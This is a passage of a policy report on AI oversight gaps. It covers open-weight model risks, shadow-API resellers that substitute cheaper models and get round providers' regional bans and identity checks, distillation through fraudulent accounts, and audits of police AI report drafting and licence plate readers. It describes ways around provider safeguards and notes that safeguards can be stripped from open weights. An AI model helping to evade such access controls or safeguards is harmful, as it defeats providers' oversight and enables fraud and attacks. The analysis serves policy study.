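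Filtering looks even less promising for hacking, because the skill overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Z.ai was trying to build a stronger coding agent, and the resulting model was also very good at discovering exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai said these skills advanced faster than expected during post-training, the stage after the bulk of a model's training. A filter on the earlier data might therefore have missed much of the problem.

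### How much risk a release adds

According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Kimi K3's low price, coding skill and lack of guardrails delighted technologists and alarmed security officials. In late July 2026, technology companies published a letter asking the US government not to restrict open models prematurely. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* counted 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon. The letter, as posted by Microsoft (2026), concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Many signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. AMD, for instance, sells chips that run open models.

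Much of the dispute is about what to compare an open release against. AISI regards the open release of a model with dangerous capabilities as a persistent and irreversible risk. Supporters of openness ask how much more harm people could do with the model than they already could with search engines, existing software and older models. If an equally capable open model is already available, a new one may add almost no risk.

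*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reasonably suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had done badly on exploit tasks. GLM-5.3 did much better on the same benchmark. In Anthropic's tests, it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for the closed Claude Mythos Preview, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Anthropic's set-up may have differed from the governments'. Even so, K3's poor results are weak evidence about the open models that came after it.

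Comparing each release only with the one before it also hides the cumulative effect. Ten releases could each pass the test by adding only a little to what an attacker can do, yet together add a lot. It is better to ask what the new model makes possible for the first time without a provider's safeguards. By this measure, the first open model that can reliably build exploits adds a great deal, while a second one released a month later adds little.

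A single developer or country can achieve only so much by withholding a model, because the delay lasts only until somebody else releases a similar one. The delay can still help if people use it to fix their systems. A bank with a security team might repair most of its known flaws in four months, but a town with no technician might repair none. Open weights also help attackers more than they help defenders who lack the staff to use the model.

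### Independence and adoption

Governments often want open models so that no foreign company can cut them off. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that countries increasingly see open weights as the most practical way to avoid lock-in to one vendor. Open models also allow more specialised tools. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that a company with a closed model will build only a limited number of products around it, whereas anyone can build one around an open model. That could matter to a country whose language is too small a market for the big providers.

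There are few solid figures on how many agencies, small firms or lower-income states use open models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter article, counts six national model projects built at least partly on models from the French company Mistral, including projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, none of which is a lower-income country. The Atlantic Council reports that China's President Xi Jinping promised in July 2026 to help developing countries build AI capacity, a day after 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Neither the promise nor the membership shows how many developing countries run a Chinese model.

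Download counts are easier to get, and they suggest that adoption does not simply follow capability. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. After a month, it had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. But downloads are an unreliable measure of use, because a hosting company may download a model once and serve it to a thousand towns, while a researcher's script may download it every night. The hospital's cost comparison also suggests that many small recipients will use open models through a host, so they would not appear in the download figures and would still depend on an outside company.

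States that run the models themselves do gain some independence, because a ministry that has the weights can keep using them whatever the US or Chinese government decides. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's proposed export controls of October 2026, which cover 23 AI technologies, would exclude anything already public through an open-source release. But EconoTimes reports that the controls would apply to restricted technology sent abroad for local deployment. A ministry that runs GLM-5.3 can therefore expect to keep it, but cannot count on getting the weights of its successor.

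The ministry still needs chips, hosting and engineers. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that Chinese companies give the weights away to sell the products and services around them, which creates a new dependence. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* similarly argues that the leading providers' advantage increasingly comes from their infrastructure, safety tools and compliance systems. In the hospital's budget, the weights were free and everything else cost $148,000 a year. Smaller states could share these costs. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware for countries that want to avoid depending on America or China, but considers it viable only if they agree on standards and pool their purchasing.

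### Whether openness helps auditing

The companies' letter also says that open weights let organisations evaluate models for their own needs, and they do remove some obstacles. The hospital can test a model on patients' records without sending them to another company. It can change one input at a time and see how that affects the answer, and it can repeat an old request on exactly the same version months later. Outside testers no longer depend on the developer's hosting, which restricted the British and American tests of Kimi K3. AISI also does safety research that is possible only with access to a model's weights.

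But the hospital still needs someone who can design the tests and judge the answers. The weights are unlabelled numbers, so a nurse would have to compare the summaries with patients' records. Researchers exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis alarm without access to its weights, which suggests that skill and local data can matter more than being able to inspect the model.

CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking shows the kind of skill involved. CAISI asked the model politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured how often its answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The rate was about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. A ministry that served Chinese speakers but tested the model only in Spanish would have concluded there was no problem. To find the problem, it would have needed a Chinese speaker and a good set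 of questions, but not the weights, because it could have asked the questions through an API.

No one seems to have directly tested whether open weights help recipients audit a model. Researchers could give some hospitals the weights of a summary tool and others only the finished service, then count the faults each group found. Until someone does this, the more plausible benefit is indirect. A few skilled organizations can examine an open model without the developer's cooperation and publish what they find. A small hospital can read CAISI's results for free, but they apply to the weights CAISI downloaded. If a vendor has since compressed or retrained the model, the hospital has to test the version its doctors use.

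## Resale and unauthorised access

A small hospital that gets AI through its records vendor depends on at least two other companies, and may unknowingly depend on more. The vendor might hire a contractor to build the discharge-summary feature, and the contractor might buy access to the model from a reseller at a tenth of the official price. The doctors would see the same button and similar summaries. The hospital's contract would name the vendor and perhaps the model, but not the reseller.

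### Documented resale and shadow APIs

Reselling access to AI models is an ordinary business. Microsoft's Azure cloud sells access to OpenAI's models, and OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many models and discloses where it sends them. A contractor can also run a tool on the customer's own account with the provider. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these as legitimate channels. The study, mainly from the German information security research centre CISPA, defines a "shadow API" as a service that sells indirect access to proprietary models through its own accounts or credits, bypasses the provider's regional restrictions and does not disclose where its access comes from.

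A shadow API may deliver exactly what it advertises, but the customer has little to go on if it does not.

| | Documented reseller | Shadow API |
|---|---|---|
| Who the user is | The reseller knows and can tell the provider | The provider sees only the reseller's accounts |
| Which model answers | The reseller names it, and risks its contract by lying | The customer has only the seller's word |
| Logs | A contract can settle who keeps them and for how long | The seller can read, keep or sell every request |
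| Terms | Written terms with each company in the chain | Often none |
| Someone to complain to | A registered company | Usually an individual, who may disappear |

Suppose again that a summary omits a patient's allergy. If the resale is documented, the hospital asks the vendor, the vendor asks the contractor, and the contractor asks the reseller. This is slow, but each of them has to answer whoever asked it. If the contractor used a shadow API, the inquiry probably stops at the contractor.

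The provider's filters still check each request, but the provider also cannot tell which of the reseller's customers sent it or what else that person has asked. If it closes the account, the person can continue through another one. Kirk (2026) writes in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that investigators find it much harder to trace an attack to its source when the attacker used a stolen AI account.

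A police force in a powerful state can lose track of where its requests go. 안 (2026), in the Korean column *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded their own customers' questions to Claude. It said the forwarded material included footage from hundreds of street cameras in Chengdu and data from engineers building a case-management system for a local Chinese police bureau. China's internet regulator then investigated both companies. Anthropic competes with them, and 안 discloses a business partnership with MiniMax, another company the report accused. If the allegation is right, Chinese police data went to an American company that does not sell to China.

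### The CISPA audit

Zhang and colleagues found shadow APIs by reading other researchers' code. They began with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences and identified 92 projects that used AI models through an API. Of these, 21 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same services, and repeated this until they found no new services. In total, they found 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

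These customers were AI researchers, who are better placed than almost anyone to check what they are buying. Most of them worked in places such as China, where official access is restricted, so the share of 21 in 92 does not indicate how often an American hospital's contractor does the same.

Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results, leaving customers with no one to ask about past answers.

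Between September and December 2025, the team tested three of the services, which it calls A, E and H. It bought access to eight models from each and compared these 24 endpoints (each is one model sold by one service) with the official versions. The largest drop was on MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82 per cent correctly through the official API and about 37 per cent through each of the three resellers. On a legal reasoning test, its scores through the resellers were 40 to 43 percentage points below its official score. Other endpoints did much better. In science and mathematics, service E was on average less than three points below the official results.

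Harmfulness scores were sometimes lower and sometimes higher through resellers than through official services. Under one attack designed to make models answer harmful requests, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. Under another attack, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through the official service and 0.04 through service A. Someone testing a model's safeguards through a reseller could therefore think they are stronger or weaker than they are.

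### What a fingerprint can show

To find out which models the services were really using, the team sent each endpoint a set of questions and compared its answers with those of 60 known models, a method called fingerprinting. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the model the service advertised.

| Model on sale | Service | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B, a small open model |
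| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B, a small open model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | An older DeepSeek model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the extended reasoning |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A and E | Gemini-2.5-flash |

In the last four of these cases, the matched model has a higher official price than the one advertised. A dishonest seller has no obvious reason to supply a more expensive model, so the seller may have routed requests carelessly, or the program may have confused closely related models. The other seven mismatches are more consistent with cheating.

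A match is evidence, but not proof, of which model a service uses. The program always picks the nearest of its 60 models, so if the service uses a model that is not among them, the program will name whichever one writes most like it. Hidden instructions from the reseller could also change how a model answers. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six endpoints of their own. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3 per cent of the time and missed substitutes 5 per cent of the time. With a 3 per cent false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so random error is a poor explanation for 11 flags. But that rate comes from a simple laboratory set-up, and real services may be more complicated.

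The GPT-5 result is a reason to treat fingerprint matches with caution. At services A and E the fingerprint matched GLM-4-9B, yet accuracy on a hard mathematics competition was only 2 to 8 percentage points below that of the official GPT-5. A second statistical test confirmed that the answers differed from the official ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can resemble the real model on standard tasks, but this is hard to believe here, because Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size to GLM-4-9B, solved about 3 per cent of the same problems in their tests. The resellers may have sent some requests to GPT-5 and others to a cheaper model, or the fingerprint match may have been wrong.

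Gemini-2.5-flash had the correct fingerprint at all three services, so its MedQA collapse is not evidence of substitution. Qian (2026), in an investigation for the newsletter ChinaTalk, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* both cite the score as a sign of model swapping, and both mistakenly report that Zhang and colleagues tested all 17 services. The team guesses that the resellers used the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money. Three separately run services had almost the same score, which suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier.

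Wrong answers matter more to a hospital than their cause. A hospital that checked only the fingerprint would have accepted the resold service, but a doctor could easily catch the errors by asking it 30 exam questions with known answers. The official model would get about 25 right and the resold one about 11.

The results do not extend to the other 14 services. The team chose the three for their popularity, accessibility and range of models rather than at random. Their results also varied widely, with five of eight endpoints failing the fingerprint test at service A, four at H and two at E. All 17 services came from academic code, so they may not represent the wider market. The results also cover only a few months in 2025, and a reseller can change models overnight.

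Zhang and colleagues also report that price did not predict the loss of accuracy, though with only 24 endpoints the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect. A high price did not guarantee good service. Service A, for example, charged the full official price for the endpoint whose output resembled GLM-4-9B's.

### The discounted market for Claude

Most of the 2026 investigations into resale have been about Claude, although none of the 24 endpoints was a Claude model. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but Qian found Chinese resellers offering it to students, professors, programmers and companies at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. Some customers build the access into their own products, so a firm could buy one without knowing that it depended on a shadow API.

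Resellers can charge so little because they have three sources of profit. They get much of their access for less than it is worth, through free trial credits, shared subscriptions and sometimes stolen cards. They can also supply a cheaper model than the one they advertise. At the prices AISI found for cyber tasks, a reseller that charged a tenth of Opus 4.5's official price and secretly used DeepSeek V4 Pro would receive $1.25 per task and spend $0.28. Finally, resellers can sell their customers' requests and Claude's answers as training data for other models, which several Chinese developers said was the real source of profit.

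The evidence that resellers trade in logs is weaker than the evidence for their low prices. In May, Qian could not verify that resellers were systematically selling logs, and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a newsletter article, notes that much of the investigation rests on interviews and circumstantial evidence. According to 안, Anthropic's September report alleged that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought stored conversations from a resale service. This allegation concerns only one buyer and comes from a company with a grievance. Still, a hospital whose contractor used such a service would have no way to stop it from selling patients' records.

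Nobody has a good count of the resellers. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites one occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its about 30 tenants were resellers. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) gives a third-hand figure of tens of thousands nationwide.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the results. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which would not look odd for a busy programmer, and Anthropic says the pattern became clear only across hundreds of accounts.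 One resale network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns using technical records and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity, but outsiders cannot check most of this.

The market extends beyond China. Kirk, who works for the identity-security company Okta, found an English-language service with nearly 900 active users. It charged 5 to 15 per cent of the official price, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. Some of the cost falls on people whose accounts criminals have stolen. One software architect received a bill for $25,000, and an organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone contained the fraud. Okta sells protection against this kind of theft, so it has reason to pick striking examples.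 But a small firm that checks its AI bill once a month is an easy victim, and a $25,000 bill could ruin it. Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, argues that providers should let customers set a spending limit at which access stops, which would protect the firm even if nobody was watching.

### Resold access and cyberattacks

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It said the attacks were cheap largely because attackers could combine freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC named open models and resellers together, so the resellers' share of the problem is unclear. It also said that the attacks exploit old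 weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

If every reseller were shut down, an attacker who can run an open model could still use one, but it would be a few months behind the frontier, and they would lose the anonymity of a shared account. A resold Claude model still has Anthropic's filters, while an attacker can strip the safeguards from open weights. Resale is therefore most dangerous when a new frontier model can do something harmful that no open model can, and its filters do not reliably catch it.

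### Bans, identity checks and reseller terms

Anthropic has tightened its access rules several times. In September 2025 it barred companies more than half owned by firms based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Some users reported losing their accounts after verifying a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes the latest version of the policy, from November.

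These rules also have to work inside documented channels, where a reputable reseller can know a customer's name without knowing who owns the company. In July, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* (2026) reported allegations that companies including Ant Financial and ByteDance had accessed Claude through overseas subsidiaries and cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure.

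An identity check confirms that a real person opened an account, but not who uses it afterwards. Qian reports that brokers recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks, and compares this to an earlier black market in which iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. Suppose a borrowed identity also costs $30. If the account survives long enough to sell $300 of access, the check costs the reseller a tenth of its revenue. If the provider closes the account after $20 of sales, the reseller loses money. Identity checks are therefore more useful to a provider that detects resale quickly. Criminals can also reuse the identities of the people who passed the checks to commit fraud.

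Identity checks on individuals work poorly for small public bodies, because a town's account might depend on the passport of a clerk who leaves next year. It would be more sensible for a provider to verify the town itself through an official address or a public register.

Terms of service have the most effect on resellers with something to lose. A cloud company that broke its agreement with a provider could lose a large business, whereas an anonymous seller can open new accounts. Providers' agreements with documented resellers could require them to identify their customers, keep logs for a set period and tell customers when a model changes. The hospital can also require the vendor to name every company that handles a request and to show an invoice from the provider or an authorised reseller. A purchasing clerk could check this without knowing anything about AI.

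Qian and other critics object that restrictions and high prices create the demand for shadow APIs. They argue that every new barrier creates a business in getting round it, much as China's internet censorship created a market for evasion tools. The forum post *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* calls the resale market the natural result of the bans. The pattern of supply partly supports this, since ITPro reports that Chinese-language offers of cheap access are more numerous and larger in scale than English-language ones.

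Lifting the regional bans would not end resale, because the English-language market exists where people can already buy Claude legally. No reasonable discount could match the price of stolen access, and some discounts add to the supply of resold access. Zhang and colleagues recommend cheaper official access for academics, which would give honest researchers an alternative. But Anthropic says that fraudsters most often exploit educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes, so such discounts need good checks on who receives them.

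Continued resale also does not show that the controls have failed. Tom's Hardware takes Qian's findings to suggest that each new control created a market for evasion and did not reduce unauthorised access overall. Qian describes the market in detail but does not measure unauthorised use before and after each control, or estimate how much there would have been without the controls. A provider could help settle this by introducing identity checks in some countries before others and publishing how much suspected resale it found in each.

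## Oversight gaps in local government and policing

A local government can lose track of the AI its staff use even when no reseller is involved, because any employee can open a free chatbot account in a browser. In July 2026, Silva and colleagues reported a survey of 35 local officials in Pennsylvania, mostly senior staff in boroughs and townships with 5,000 to 20,000 residents. Two-thirds used generative AI for work at least once a month, mainly to write, summarise or take meeting notes, and more than a quarter used free personal accounts for work tasks. Most had no policy on generative AI, although more than half of those without one said it would be valuable.

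Only two respondents said that their leaders actively discouraged AI, while around two-fifths described their leaders' position as neutral or unclear. Half named a lack of staff expertise as the main barrier to responsible use, ahead of budgets at 38 per cent. Respondents were far more interested in basic training and in seeing how nearby governments use AI than in written guidance, so sending every town a model policy would probably achieve little by itself.

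These percentages are rough. Even a random sample of 35 would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, and this one was self-selected, so people interested in AI may be overrepresented. The survey covered only small governments, so it cannot show whether large ones do better. Respondents reported their policies and habits, not mistakes. A clerk who uses a chatbot to tidy up the minutes may do no harm even without a policy. A handful of respondents mentioned surveillance and identification, which are more worrying.

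### Ways around the purchasing office

When a city buys software through a formal competition, it publishes its requirements, scores vendors' proposals and negotiates a contract. Staff can ask about errors at each step. In interviews between December 2023 and June 2024, city employees told Johnson and colleagues about several ways that cities end up using AI without some or all of these steps. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a companion guide to the interview study, adds that contractors increasingly use AI to do the work a city has hired them for.

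| Route | How it works | What the city misses |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchase | An employee pays with a city card, below the price that triggers a competition | Competing bids, and usually any negotiation of terms |
| Free tool | An employee signs up online | Often any review at all |
| Donation | A company, university or foundation gives a department the tool | Competing bids, and sometimes a contract |
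| Piggyback contract | The city adopts a contract that another government negotiated | The chance to add its own terms on AI |
| New feature | A vendor adds AI to software the city already uses | A decision to buy |
| Contractor's AI | A company uses AI in work it does for the city | Perhaps the knowledge that AI is involved |

Price thresholds can miss risky AI tools because some are cheap or free. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities without a formal competition between vendors. This is plausible, but it rests on interviews rather than a count of purchases. Cities can close some of these gaps. One of the seven cities reviews anything that involves a vendor, including donations, and three have set up a separate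 AI review, which can also cover free tools.

Staff also said that some vendors would not tell them whether their training data included copyrighted material, or whether they would train models on the city's data. Others, they said, refused to hand over data they had collected on employees or residents. Sometimes staff did not ask the right questions. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor.

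An employee's authority mattered as much as their knowledge. When a vendor told one IT director that basic performance information was "proprietary", city policy allowed her to refuse the purchase, and she did. A drone company, by contrast, was open about the limits of its technology, which helped its customer avoid flying the drones where they would be inaccurate.

The study is more useful for understanding how AI gets past review than for estimating how often this happens in small towns. The researchers found cities through personal contacts and did not interview vendors. Ten of the 19 interviewees worked for cities with more than 500,000 residents, and the study counted any city below 200,000 as small. In a town of 8,000 where one clerk handles all purchasing, fewer purchases may go unnoticed, but the clerk has no AI reviewer to send them to.

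### What AI inventories reveal

Federal agencies have to list their AI uses, so researchers have at least some data on them. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that no small agency (fewer than 1,000 employees) contributed to the 2023 inventory, while 11 did in 2025. Those 11 listed 60 uses in total, or about five each, compared with an average of 211 at large agencies.

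Small agencies that reported no AI in 2023 may have adopted it later, or they may already have had it and not listed it. Agencies report their own AI use, and some offices are unsure what to include. The White House budget office clarified its reporting guidance in 2024 and 2025.

In the inventory, more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information about measures such as testing, monitoring and appeals. Most of these gaps are probably at larger agencies, because small agencies listed only 60 uses of any kind. When an entry on testing is blank, the public cannot tell whether anyone ran a test.

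A city can also have trouble compiling a list of its own AI uses. For its *Artificial Intelligence Audit* (2026), Fort Worth's Department of Internal Audit surveyed 27 city departments. Eighteen used AI, five said they did not, and four did not respond. The auditors found no policy breaches and saw evidence that staff checked AI output, but much of that evidence came from interviews and from demonstrations by employees who knew an auditor was watching. The auditors also acknowledged that it can be hard to distinguish AI's work from an employee's. They left the comparison of free and purchased software to a later audit, so this one provides little information about tools that staff use without going through the purchasing office.

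### Police reports drafted by AI

About three-quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and so very few IT staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Some of them can now buy software that drafts officers' reports. The best documented product is Draft One, from Axon, which also makes body cameras. It transcribes body camera audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative with bracketed gaps for the officer to fill. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that they have reviewed it and enters it into the police records system.

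EFF, a digital-rights group that wants police to stop using AI drafting software, investigated the records the software keeps. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words came from the AI. Techdirt, which reprinted the investigation, quotes an Axon product manager saying the company did not store the original draft "by design", to avoid "disclosure headaches" for customers.

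Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida required a disclosure at the bottom of each such report, so its staff could list them just by searching for the words "draft one". They found more than 3,000 from about four months. A police force of five officers could adopt the same rule for free.

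Axon has since changed the software. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) lists usage reports and a report on the retention of original AI drafts. California now requires police to keep the first draft, according to EFF. EFF's earlier conclusion that nobody could meaningfully audit Draft One therefore looks out of date for forces that use the new features, but the drafts that the older version discarded cannot be recovered.

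An outside audit of police in Las Cruces, New Mexico, has encountered this problem. The city employs OIR Group, a Californian firm, to review closed investigations into possible police misconduct. According to the Albuquerque Journal's *Police audit includes warning about AI-generated reports*, after someone challenged parts of one report as inaccurate, the officer could not recall which sections the AI had written. In another case, the auditors found very similar phrasing in different employees' reports. This could weaken the reports as evidence, because a second account adds support only if it is independent of the first.

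OIR evaluated 12 investigations, not a sample of AI-drafted reports, so its findings don't show how often those reports contain errors. Police in Boulder, Colorado, tried a more direct check, a monthly audit that compared AI-drafted reports with video footage.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave experienced police officers prewritten reports containing deliberate errors. The officers missed many of them, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They might do better at work, since this was a university exercise and nobody had trained them to edit AI text. But a signed statement that an officer has reviewed a draft is weak evidence that the draft is accurate.

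Developers testing their own system got a more favourable result. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), experts compared 113 pairs of reports without knowing which ones the AI had helped to write. The AI-assisted reports scored slightly higher on all six measures, and the difference was statistically significant on two. The two studies are compatible, because a report can be complete, neutral and coherent and still be wrong about who held a knife.

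Officers' impressions of time saved are a poor substitute for measuring it. In the developers' study, officers claimed that the system saved about 22 minutes per report. A criminologist compared time stamps at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, and found that Draft One had saved no time, although most officers thought it had.

### Licence plate readers

A plate reader photographs passing cars, reads their number plates and checks them against lists of stolen or wanted vehicles. It also stores the records for police to search later. A misread plate may lead an officer to stop the wrong driver, and someone could search a driver's movements without good reason. Most audits focus on the searches.

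Flock Safety, the largest US provider of automated licence plate readers (ALPRs), logs every search. According to the San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury's *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026), the logs record which agency searched, when, and the reason the user gave, but not what happened to the results. In 13.1 per cent of the 2025 searches that agencies across California made of one local force's data, the only reason given was "Investigation". An officer can also run a search for a federal agent who has no right to the data, and the log entry will look like any other.

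The amount of checking a police force must do depends heavily on how widely it shares its data. A force's own searches filled at most a few hundred rows of a spreadsheet, which one person can read. Searches by other agencies could exceed 25,000 a month, and the jury had to load them into a database. Checking 25,000 searches at ten seconds each would take about 69 hours. The town of Woodside shares its data with three other agencies and the city of San Bruno with 335. Wide sharing can help catch criminals who cross city boundaries, but a small force that shares with only a few neighbours has a much better chance of noticing misuse.

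The jury also rated local forces' audits of their own use of plate readers. These forces work under the same state law and nearly all use Flock's cameras, so the ratings allow a rare direct comparison of small and large forces. A "strong" audit substantiated compliance with the law and the force's own policy. The table groups 16 towns and cities by 2020 census population.

| Population | Places | Audit rated strong | Rated partial or weak | No audit provided | Rated strong, with no adverse finding on audits |
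|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12,000 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 28,000–45,000 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Over 65,000 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is included because the jury's ratings and formal findings do not fully agree. The jury rated the audits in seven of these places strong, but it also found that the audit reports from four of the seven were insufficient to show compliance. The small towns did no worse than the cities on either measure, but they are unusual small towns. Atherton and Woodside are among the richest in the country, and the county sheriff's office runs Woodside's cameras. The results show that a small population does not rule out good auditing, but they don't show whether a poor town could do the same.

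The jury attributed most of the recent improvements to changes Flock made to its default settings. In March 2025 the company removed the option for Californian forces to share data nationwide. The change applied to every force in the state, including those that had never looked at their settings. By December the jury found no force in the county sharing data outside the state.

Large cities with professional auditors also lose records. In its *APD License Plate Reader Audit Report* (2025), Austin's Office of the City Auditor examined nine months of a police trial of license plate cameras. Police estimated that the cameras had made 75 million scans, but the auditors could verify only about 11 million. The rest came from Flock's cameras, whose records were available for only seven days, and police staff had not always saved them in time.

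The Austin auditors also read all 286 forms that officers completed after an alert led them to stop a car or try to, and found no unjustified stops. This is reassuring, but officers wrote the forms themselves, and the forms would not include a misread plate that did not lead to a stop.

Minnesota law requires an independent audit of police plate readers every two years, even for very small forces. The city of Wyoming, Minnesota, has about 8,000 residents and four cameras. The Minnesota Security Consortium's *Wyoming Police Department 2026 ALPR Audit (Flock System)* (2026) examined user accounts, data retention and a month of requests from other agencies, and found that the police complied with the law. The auditor checked mainly what the law lists. The published summary calls the system "an effective law enforcement tool", but gives no figures on misread plates or solved crimes.

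When the law does not settle who audits and what they check, officials can end up arguing over the audit itself. In Troy, New York, police prepared a report on their Flock cameras to help the council decide on new rules. One council member called it incomplete, while the mayor replied that police had supplied what the council asked for, according to WAMC's *Rollout of Troy Flock camera audit leads to arguments, accusations* (2026). Cities can also have difficulty finding an auditor. San José Spotlight reports that Palo Alto's regular auditor was unable to review the city's cameras, so the city gave the job to OIR Group, which already audited its police.

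### Free trials and donations

Police can also get surveillance tools for free, which may leave the council with no spending to vote on. EFF, which campaigns against such tools, gives examples specific enough to check. In Fall River, Massachusetts, police decided not to fund a gunshot detector that cost $90,000 a year and often gave false alarms, then kept using it when the company offered it for free. In San Francisco, the billionaire Chris Larsen gave $9.4 million for a police centre that combines several surveillance technologies. Johnson and colleagues cite an earlier case in which the data company Palantir gave New Orleans predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift".

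A tool that a city first gets for free can become a recurring expense. A $50,000 grant paid for the first year of a Flock system in Sumner, Washington, after which the city owed about $39,000 a year. By then officers may rely on the cameras, which makes it harder for a council to stop paying. Even a council vote against a system may not end its use. In May 2025 Denver's council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension of its Flock contract, but the mayor's office kept the cameras running while a task force reviewed them.

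A trial can also be the best way to test a tool before buying it. Manchester was the first police department to try Draft One, and dropped it in 2024. Anchorage, Alaska, stopped using it the same year because it saved no time. The small police force in Grover Beach, California, completed a pilot and found the price of $65 per officer per month too high, according to New Times. A trial helps oversight when somebody measures the results and the agency drops the tool if they are poor. In Fall River, by contrast, the detector stayed in place after the police had decided it was not worth paying for.

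Councils have become more willing to refuse surveillance technology. *Procurement Power*, another EFF review, counts at least 23 jurisdictions, including Austin, that ended, cancelled or rejected Flock programmes in 2025. These decisions required a majority vote rather than a technical team, so small jurisdictions could make them too, provided the council knew the system existed.

### Missing records and actual harm

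A missing policy or audit does not mean that anyone was harmed. The clearest evidence of improper use comes from license plate readers. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) reports that in July 2025 police in Berkeley, California, discovered in their own audit that outside agencies had searched the city's data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of two federal immigration and border agencies. Police found these searches because the users had typed a revealing reason, and would have had a much harder time catching someone who typed "Investigation".

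The board also describes an August 2025 Illinois audit in which the secretary of state found that Flock had broken state law by giving the federal border agency access to the state's license plate data. Neither finding shows whether agents detained anyone as a result. Other audits have found nothing wrong. Pasadena Now's *Audit Finds No Misuse of Pasadena Police Flock License Plate Reader System* (2026) reports that the searches auditors reviewed had legitimate purposes, although auditors doing such a review would have trouble detecting an officer who passed results to someone else.

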